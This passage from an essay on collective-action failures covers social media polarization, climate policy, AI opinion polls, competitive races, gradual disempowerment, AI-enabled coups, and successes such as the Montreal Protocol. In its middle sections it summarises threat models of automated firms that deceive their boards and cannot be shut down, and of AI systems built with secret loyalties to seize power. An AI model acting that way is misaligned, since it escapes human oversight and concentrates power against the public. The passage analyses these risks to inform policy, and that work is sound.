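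Piccardi and colleagues likewise found no statistically significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted things. People who saw fewer hostile posts did like and repost slightly less, and a larger experiment might have shown that the difference was real.

Even on Facebook, the loss was small. If someone spends half an hour a day there, 22 seconds is 1.2% of their time. A platform that earns $100 billion a year from advertising would lose $1.2 billion if its revenue fell in proportion. Managers with sales targets would want to avoid that loss, but it would not threaten the company's survival. Competition explains why platforms are reluctant to change their rankings, but a large, profitable platform can still choose to change them.

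In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions when ranking posts. Its staff later warned that this was making the platform angrier, according to documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted some of their proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement. If the reporting is right, managers foresaw this harm and accepted it. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they wanted to divide the public or obstruct climate policy.

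### Failures before the ranked feed

The fourth link is that changed attitudes prevent collective action, and the history of climate policy counts against this claim. The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution in 1997, almost seven years before Facebook existed. Twitter still showed posts in chronological order when the Copenhagen summit ended without an overarching agreement in 2009 and when the Senate abandoned the Waxman–Markey bill in 2010. Facebook had started ranking posts by then, but the obstacles to the agreement and the bill were already familiar from the 1990s.

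Governments have also achieved some of their largest climate successes since ranked feeds became common. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and the United States passed its largest climate law in 2022. This doesn't show that platforms helped, since solar power also became much cheaper over those years. But ranked feeds can't be the main explanation for climate delay, given these successes and the earlier failures that happened before the feeds existed.

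Platforms might still have made recent policy weaker than it would otherwise have been, though any such effect would probably vary by country. Schäfer and Metag found no uniform "social media effect" across regions and platforms, and Metag warns against generalizing from X in the United States to Weibo in China. China is the world's largest emitter, and its government controls what people can post.

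### How much support people think there is

Most surveys find that people support climate action, which suggests that platforms have not turned them against it. In 2021 and 2022, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming and 69% were willing to contribute 1% of their income. In the richest fifth of countries, 62% were willing to contribute that much. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of 63 countries, found average support of 72% for a range of climate policies and majority support in every country.

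People underestimate how common this support is. When Andre and his colleagues asked respondents how many others in their country would give 1% of their income, the average guess was 43%, according to Our World in Data. They argue that this pessimism is harmful because people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when they think that others will. Suppose a woman is willing to pay if at least half of her neighbours are. She refuses if she thinks that only 43% are willing, but she would pay if she knew that the real figure was 69%. This is a stag hunt in which better information could be enough to bring about cooperation.

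It suggests another way for platforms to weaken collective action. If sceptics are unusually visible online, a person can keep supporting climate policy but conclude that hardly anyone else does. Andre and his colleagues think that media attention to a small number of sceptics and the efforts of special interest groups have contributed to this misperception. They did not test how much of it comes from social media.

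More recent research casts doubt on both the misperception and the remedy. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that Kevin Tiede and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, they asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it.

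| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

People slightly underestimated what others would promise but greatly overestimated what those others would do. Across other policies and habits, participants tended to underestimate high figures and overestimate low ones. Tiede attributes this pattern to the difficulty of estimating numbers for large groups rather than to ignorance or bias. On that view, people would underestimate support for a popular cause even if they had never used social media.

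This can't fully explain the 43% in the global survey. Guesses that drift towards the middle should fall between 50% and the true figure of 69%, but the average was below both, so some of the pessimism seems real. But people who expect their neighbours to do less than they promise may be right.

Tiede and colleagues also tried correcting the misperception. Telling people that 68% of others were willing to contribute made them more likely to say they would donate, but it had no clear effect on donations. This is limited evidence against the idea that people are only waiting to learn that others agree with them. A sudden request to give 1% of one's income to a particular charity is a hard test, and they accept that more time and a choice of charity might have produced more donations. Voting for a policy that binds everyone also differs from donating alone, since a voter knows the others will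 have to pay too.

### Most Americans want slower AI

American opinion on AI is even harder to reconcile with the claim that platforms divide people too much to agree. Several polls in 2026 asked whether AI was developing too fast.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | — | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

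The first figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the last from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In another poll by YouGov (2026) at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was wider in October, when about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. By then, President Trump had argued against a slowdown, which may have influenced some of his supporters.

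The wording of a question can change the answers substantially, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When Pew offered a neutral option, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. But in all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

In September 73% of Americans were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

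Americans formed these opinions while using platforms that rank posts by engagement. Such platforms may have helped spread the alarm, since frightening posts about AI hold attention too. Either way, they did not stop most people in both parties from wanting more caution.

### Why majorities don't get their way

If most people already want action, something other than public opposition must be holding it back. Part of the explanation is that people accept a goal more readily than a particular way of reaching it. Andre and his colleagues say that support for a specific climate policy depends on whether people think it is effective and fair, and on who backs it. Canadians wanted climate action but disliked their carbon charge. Similarly, the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though this doesn't show how much they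 would give up for a slower pace.

People who want the same thing may also disagree about who should do it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development of AI in December 2025. But 28% thought the technology industry should oversee it, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. Any proposal would therefore have started without majority support for the body it put in charge, even though most voters shared its aim. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which likewise shows majority support for more regulation but not for any particular law.

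Politicians can ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. The October poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters who wanted AI to slow down had no obvious party to support, so neither party had much to lose by disappointing them. But a small industry or a group of worried workers knows exactly which bill it wants to stop, and in the United States it needs to win at only one veto point.

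Campaigners can sometimes persuade people who quietly support a cause to advocate for it. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 people in the United States. The most consistently effective one stressed that people can make a difference together and that taking part feels good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. If messages can increase advocacy that much, a feed full of posts about how hopeless politics is might reduce it, but the platform experiments did not measure this.

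Affective polarization could also block a popular policy without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose all voters want a climate law and value it as much as 10 degrees on the feeling thermometer, but only one party's candidate offers it. Supporters of the other party will switch if they prefer their own party by less than 10 degrees, and stay loyal if they prefer it by more. If a less divisive feed narrowed every gap by 1.5 degrees, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, supporters with gaps between 10 and 11.5 degrees would switch. If the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that is 1.5% of the other party's supporters. A shift of that size could decide a close election, and therefore whether the law passes, but most of the other party's supporters would still vote against a law they wanted.

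## Can a society drift towards catastrophe without anyone intending it?

In that example, voters defeat a law they all want, and nobody planned the result. Some writers think competition could lead a society to disaster in much the same way. Others blame a few powerful people.

### Competition that eliminates restraint

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, made the best-known argument for drift. Moloch is a god to whom ancient peoples were said to sacrifice children. Alexander uses the name for competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value. His argument has four premises:

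1. Several parties compete on a single measure, such as profit, votes or military strength.
2. They can do better on that measure by giving up something else they value.
3. Those who give it up prosper, and those who refuse die out.
4. The parties cannot make and enforce an agreement to protect what they value.

If all four hold, every surviving competitor will have made the sacrifice, so none will be ahead and all will be worse off. They then face the same choice about the next thing they could trade away. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* lists some of Alexander's examples, including arms races, scientific research and the tactics members of Congress use to get elected.

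In one of the essay's examples, rats on an island have time to make art while food is plentiful. Their numbers grow until food runs short, and then the rats that give up art to look for food raise more young. After enough generations no artists remain, even if most of the original rats would rather have kept their art.

In the ten-country example, every country survives whatever it does. Alexander adds the possibility that competitors will be eliminated, much as Alchian did for firms, so the result no longer depends on what most competitors want.

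Alexander recognised four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken them. For example, an employer can drive workers only so hard because they need food and rest, but replacing them with machines removes that limit.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more general pattern in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to continue regardless of which people, organisations or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

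Critch's main example is an economy that automates itself. Software companies sell a program that does most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the firms and nobody can shut them down. The firms eventually use up the farmland and drinking water.

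He then changes the details. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. The ending stays the same because firms are still under pressure to produce more.

Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their common ending is not evidence that a real economy would reach it. The story also requires a technical failure. The automated firms pursue goals that their makers did not choose, and their boards cannot tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. If shareholders could see that a firm was using up their drinking water, they would order it to stop, and a firm without this failure would obey.

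### How strong does the competition have to be?

Competition eliminates restraint quickly only when restraint is expensive. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size. The ruthless group reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year. The generous group earns the same return on its investments but spends part of its profits on something else it values, such as keeping human staff.

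| Share of profits the generous companies spend | Their annual growth | Their share of the combined business after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

A company that spends 5% of its profits in this way still has most of its original market share a century later, while one that spends half nearly disappears. Faster growth would make these losses happen sooner, so Alexander's argument would be stronger in an economy that AI had greatly accelerated. It is also stronger when profits are thin, because even a small extra cost can bankrupt a company.

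Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that his pessimism would fail if they were only 95% selfish. Whether it would depends on the size of the group. In the ten-country example, abating costs a country 3.5 and gains every country 1. A country that gave others' gains 5% of the weight of its own would value abating at 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.45, and would still not abate. The weight would have to be about 28%. With a hundred countries, 5% would be enough, because the country would value abating at 5.95. A little concern for others can therefore make a large difference when many people benefit, provided that those who act on it stay in business.

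Governments can also limit competition. When the US government held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Alexander's fourth premise was false, at least for a few weeks.

### Institutions that need people less

Critch's story depends on machines whose goals conflict with human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system followed its instructions. Its premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people.

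Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Pay for work had made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. If AI did the work, less of the money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Culture depends on people to carry it, so an idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without that limit.

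States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages could lose more than half its income in a general strike. If taxes on wages later provided only 10% of its revenue and taxes on AI companies' profits provided the rest, a strike by every worker would reduce its income by at most a tenth, as long as the AI kept running. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' cooperation less.

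They also argue that the obvious remedies could make matters worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

Some of the decline could begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If people expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer students will train for it, and employers will invest less in teaching those who do. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

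The argument depends on several demanding conditions. AI has to become better or cheaper than people in almost every role. Otherwise, the workers it replaces could move to other jobs, as workers replaced by earlier machines could. Companies and governments must also face enough pressure to adopt AI, and voters, courts and unions must all fail to protect human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control as "unintentional", with many actors contributing. Because this is a definition of the risk, it doesn't establish whether a real case would be free of intent.

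Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state needed almost nobody.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers, with many ways for one harm to reinforce another but few ways for people to push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

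He also doubts that AI would have the same effect everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control of China's economy. Some societies might therefore limit the use of AI while others adopted it quickly.

These objections make a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed, and the machine-breakers' resistance failed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and stop protests, and they expect rivalry between states to penalise those that hold back. Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a violent break in society before the technology arrives, which would be a different disaster from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

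### A small number of powerful actors

Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, rejects the idea that humanity as a whole is to blame. According to CSER, the Cambridge research centre with which he is affiliated, his BBC article *Agents of Doom* traces the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to what CSER calls "secretive, unchecked, power". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, large technology companies and the fossil fuel industry as responsible.

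Influence over these dangers is unequal. *Who shapes global risk* points out that ordinary people have no say in whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. But this inequality doesn't explain why the few people who can cause a disaster would do so. Four AI companies might all take the same risk because each fears the other three.

Kemp attributes the delay so far in acting on climate change mainly to the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it. The evidence from the Waxman–Markey bill supports a weaker claim, that lobbying was one substantial cause. Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chances of passing from slightly above even to slightly below. Kemp also calls the lock-in of fossil fuel infrastructure the main impediment to cutting emissions, and lock-in can occur without anyone obstructing climate policy.

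His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives the idea a much longer history. A "Goliath" is his name for a society in which one person or group dominates the rest through violence. Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, describes the three conditions that Kemp thinks allow Goliaths to form:

- *Lootable resources.* Rulers can see, seize and store grain, unlike most of what hunter-gatherers eat.
- *Monopolisable weapons.* A ruler who controls the supply of bronze can arm his own men and nobody else's.
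- *Caged land.* Deserts, seas or walls keep people from leaving.

Kemp thinks such societies tend to promote people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, who then compete for status and extract more from everyone else. Inequality rises until a rebellion, a drought or some other shock brings the society down. He compiled a list of more than 300 states spanning five thousand years and found that they became more vulnerable during their first 200 years and stayed that way.

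Much of this theory is about incentives. According to Wismayer, Kemp writes that the rise of one aggressive city-state led its neighbours to turn to strongmen of their own for protection. If so, concentrated power was partly a result of competition, and a peaceful ruler might not have lasted. Removing one tyrant would not help much if the society tended to promote another like him. Kemp's case for intent is strongest where a ruler had a real choice, such as when he started a war for glory against a neighbour that posed no threat.

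### Seizing power with AI

A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describes a more deliberate danger. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. The plot against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that followed the plotters' orders would have removed that obstacle.

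Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three ways in which a small group could use AI to take power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later bought. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers. They recommend inspecting models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

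These coups are also possible only if AI can do the work of the people it replaces, a few people control it, and nobody else has systems strong enough to stop them. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates some of the underlying mechanisms as fairly likely, including the replacement of human workers, but calls the overall scale of the problem highly uncertain. The extreme case in the organisation's *AI-enabled power grabs* is one person commanding an army of AI agents.

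Gradual disempowerment and an AI-enabled coup both begin when machines replace the people whose cooperation a government needs. In a coup, somebody plans to exploit that change and ends up in charge, whereas in gradual disempowerment perhaps nobody does either. The change could also begin for commercial reasons and later give someone the opportunity to stage a coup.

The proposed remedies conflict. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to stand above all competition and protect human values. Kemp thinks the main danger is a power that nobody can check. He wants randomly chosen citizens to decide questions such as whether to test a new weapon, and he wants to limit personal wealth to $10 million. A body that could halt every AI company would end the race between them, but whoever captured that body would control the world's most powerful technology.

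### Who designs the incentives?

Competition takes place under rules that people write. In Critch's story, courts cannot act against the automated firms because the main test in antitrust law is whether consumers benefit, and the firms' goods are cheap. A legislature could change that law. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies employing people pay payroll taxes and obey wage and safety laws, while few comparable rules apply to AI. That difference gives companies an incentive to replace staff, which legislators could remove.

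Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also decide which doors to open, and someone who wants to go through one can pay others to open it. AI companies spend money to influence the rules they compete under, so they help set the incentives they later cite as an excuse.

Legislators and governments also face incentives, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of intent. Legislators want to be re-elected, and governments that compete for investment may fear strict rules. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to Critch's concept, recommends looking at monopolies, regulation, regulatory capture and unions before looking at particular firms. Each has its own history, and some of the people involved may have had much less choice than others.

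Critch treats preventing harmful processes as a problem of writing better rules, and he would also give individual AI systems strong preferences against harming people. He thinks both are probably necessary.

### Call centres that replace their staff

The four tests can help separate these explanations in a simple case. Suppose several companies answer telephone calls for banks and charge €4.20 per call. A call costs them €4 with human staff, of which €3 is wages and €1 is payroll tax. With AI, the same call costs €3.50, with no payroll tax. After some of the companies switch to AI, the price falls to €3.70, and a company that keeps its staff loses 30 cents on every call.

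One company appoints a chief executive who has promised to protect jobs. If she replaces the staff anyway once the price falls, competition probably explains the decision. If her predecessor had replaced them while the price was still €4.20 and the company was profitable, he would have had more choice.

Another company might keep its staff and charge €4.50 to banks whose customers want to speak to a person. If it makes a profit, its rivals could perhaps have done the same. But if few banks will pay that much, there may be room for only one such company.

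The timing of layoffs could rule out some explanations for them. A company that dismissed its call-centre staff two years before AI could do their work was not responding to cheaper AI. It might have expected AI to improve, or lost customers and used AI as an excuse. Jedlička points out that the political reaction depends less on the true cause of job losses than on whom the public blames.

Parliament could test this further by abolishing the tax, since human staff would then cost €3 a call and AI would still cost €3.50. If the companies hired people again, that would show the tax had been sustaining the change. If they kept the AI, the reason might be that it had since become cheaper, or that the experienced staff had found other work.

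Payroll taxes are much older than AI, so the legislators who introduced them cannot have meant to favour it. But suppose parliament later proposes an equal tax of €1 on AI-handled calls, raising their cost to €4.50. If company minutes show that the managers paid lobbyists to defeat the bill, they deliberately protected an advantage nobody had designed for them.

Even so, the replacement of call-centre staff would not show that people were losing control of society. The dismissed workers could still vote, and their anger might decide the next election. For gradual disempowerment to occur, governments must also become less responsive to people whose work they no longer need. Researchers could look for this by comparing public spending and political attention in towns that lost many jobs to AI with those in similar towns that didn't.

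### Evidence and forecasts

Each theory combines claims about how societies already work with a prediction that the process will end in disaster.

| Theory | What researchers can check now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's trap | Whether companies that accept extra costs lose business to those that don't | Competition will eventually destroy everything else people value |
| Critch's automated economy | Whether firms keep automating after a change of owner or manager | Nobody will be able to shut the automated firms down |
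| Gradual disempowerment | Whether governments that need their citizens less also serve them less | People will lose their influence worldwide and permanently |
| Kemp's Goliaths | Whether inequality rose before past societies collapsed | Global society will destroy itself |
| AI-enabled coups | Whether AI models have hidden loyalties, and who can command them | A small group will take over a country without human soldiers |

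Oil states provide some evidence of what happens when governments need their citizens less. Many are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may protect citizens even when a government has oil income, although Norway still depends on its people to run the state.

Kemp found signs of growing inequality before almost every decline or collapse he studied. To establish inequality as a warning sign of collapse, he would also need to show that it grew less often in societies that survived. The collapse of a state isn't always a catastrophe for its people. Wismayer reports Kemp's finding that people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after the fall of Rome. But modern states have nuclear weapons and feed far larger populations, so ancient recoveries are a poor guide to what would follow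 a collapse now.

To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. Increases in all three would show that people were handing over decisions, but not that they had lost the ability to take them back. A bank could test for that loss by returning a task to its human staff for a month and recording whether they could still do it and what it cost.

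## What was different where coordination succeeded?

Some groups have cooperated despite the temptations described so far. Their successes are evidence about why cooperation fails elsewhere, because whatever causes failure should be weaker where groups succeed. A success might be explained by better payoffs from cooperating, new knowledge, stronger institutions or the conduct of particular people.

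### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting up to the ozone layer and releasing chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

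The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. DuPont also warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. Smith (1998) compares DuPont's conduct in this period to how several oil companies responded to the greenhouse effect in the 1990s.

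American consumers soon halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most sprays that used CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) points out that people could easily picture skin cancer and do without spray cans. Most European governments adopted only voluntary codes.

In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a 40% fall in ozone over Antarctica. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of this fall when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, so the agreement did not require conclusive proof.

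In negotiations over the 1987 treaty, the United States proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the European Community a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, with a ten-year delay for poorer countries. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 treaty only a partial solution and gives much of the credit to what followed. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

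### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in September 1986. That summer, its own scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit also mattered. Overcapacity had held down the price of CFCs for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them, but customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available. Suppose a company earns $0.05 a kilogram on 100 kilograms of CFCs and could earn $0.50 a kilogram on 40 kilograms of a substitute. A ban would raise its profit from $5 to $20.

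DuPont also expected strict American regulation without a treaty, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was no crisis requiring "unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace.

New evidence probably affected the timing of DuPont's next step. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. In mid-March, an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. Its CFC sales were $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The potential profits from substitutes had not changed in those three weeks, although Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had in effect chosen its course in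 1986.

Imperial Chemical Industries, the leading British producer, resisted regulation for longer because European companies still sold CFCs for aerosols. It too became more favourable as it saw commercial opportunities in substitutes. The two companies had different leaders, but both changed sides when regulation began to look profitable, as an incentive-based account would predict.

### What the United States stood to gain

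The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the effects of the treaty with those of the United States making the same cuts alone. Sunstein gives its estimates, with monetary values in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries carry out the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
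| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States would have gained from acting even if no other country did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because its cuts alone would only have postponed the damage.

The estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol depend on disputed assumptions, including a projection of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165. But even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have brought the United States $137 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. By contrast, influential studies of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that the United States would lose from it even if every party complied. Sunstein concludes that this difference largely explains why the United States championed the Montreal Protocol and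 rejected Kyoto.

### Trade restrictions and leadership

Some poorer countries had little health reason to join the protocol, partly because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. The protocol gave them another reason by requiring members to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from non-members. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called this use of trade restrictions novel.

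Barrett argues that these trade restrictions changed the incentive to join. In the ten-country example, a country's payoff is always 2.5 higher if it abstains. Suppose each member's trade restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.4 without affecting the member's own.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
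| 6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Once seven countries have joined, the others gain by following. The restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the difficulty is getting the first seven to join. The Montreal Protocol reduced that difficulty by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

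Other writers stress leadership and public pressure. Edward Parson, a policy scholar whom Sunstein quotes, thought the most important reason for the 50% cut was that American officials persisted with an extreme negotiating position. The United States had begun to support international controls in 1983, two years before anyone reported the ozone hole, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus had replaced Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA.

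These readings are compatible. In a stag hunt, a determined government can persuade others to take the first step, and trade restrictions can then bring in the rest. But the American officials had an unusually easy case to make. When President Reagan's advisers disagreed, a study by his Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

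The treaty that phased out CFCs also covers methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, with the same institutions and trade restrictions. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, contrasts methyl bromide's delayed phase-out with the CFC phase-out, which he considers a "best-case scenario" for producers. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate alternative to methyl bromide, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the 2005 deadline. Good institutions were therefore not enough to phase out a chemical on time when an industry expected to lose from it.

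### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to insert genes from other organisms into bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, although few people had more to gain from carrying on.

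The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them from 1979, as the feared infections did not appear.

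Scientists gave up little by holding back because the delay was short and most biology could continue. It was also hard to benefit from cheating, because scientists gain credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the violation to colleagues, journals and funders. The researchers and their staff would also have been among the first to catch a dangerous infection.

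These payoffs explain why scientists complied with the moratorium better than they explain who started it. In 1971 Berg had postponed his own tumour-virus experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected. Nobody could make him stop, and postponing it meant giving up a possible discovery.

Commercial competition soon strained the later NIH rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work. The rules did not bind companies that took no federal grants, and in 1978 one of them, Genentech, announced that it had produced human insulin in bacteria. Compliance was therefore complete for only a few months, before there was a large industry to restrain.

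### Villages that govern a commons

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed a shared resource for centuries without dividing it into private property or giving control to a central state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting a man's cows.

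In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for their starting fishing spots. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found another boat in his spot had an immediate reason to object, so the fishers monitored each other with almost no extra effort.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource usually had clear limits on who could use it, and that the users had a say in the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and grew for repeat offenders. Governments at least tolerated these local rules. In one of the failures she studied, at Bodrum in Turkey, large numbers of newcomers entered the fishery, and the fishers did not agree on effective limits.

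Institutions were the main difference in these cases. An extra cow was as tempting in Törbel as on Hardin's pasture, but the villagers had changed the payoff themselves by making offenders likely to be caught and fined.

This method is hard to extend to the whole planet. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom et al., 1999) lists some of the obstacles. The number of users is enormous, conditions change quickly, and international rules usually need the consent of each government they bind. With only one planet, people also cannot abandon a ruined commons and try again elsewhere. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate in the way a village can keep outsiders off its pasture.

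Ostrom's advice on climate change was to act at many levels instead of waiting for one treaty. For instance, a city might cut traffic because its residents want cleaner air. But free-riding still limits cities to measures that are worthwhile for their local benefits alone.

### Nordhaus's climate club

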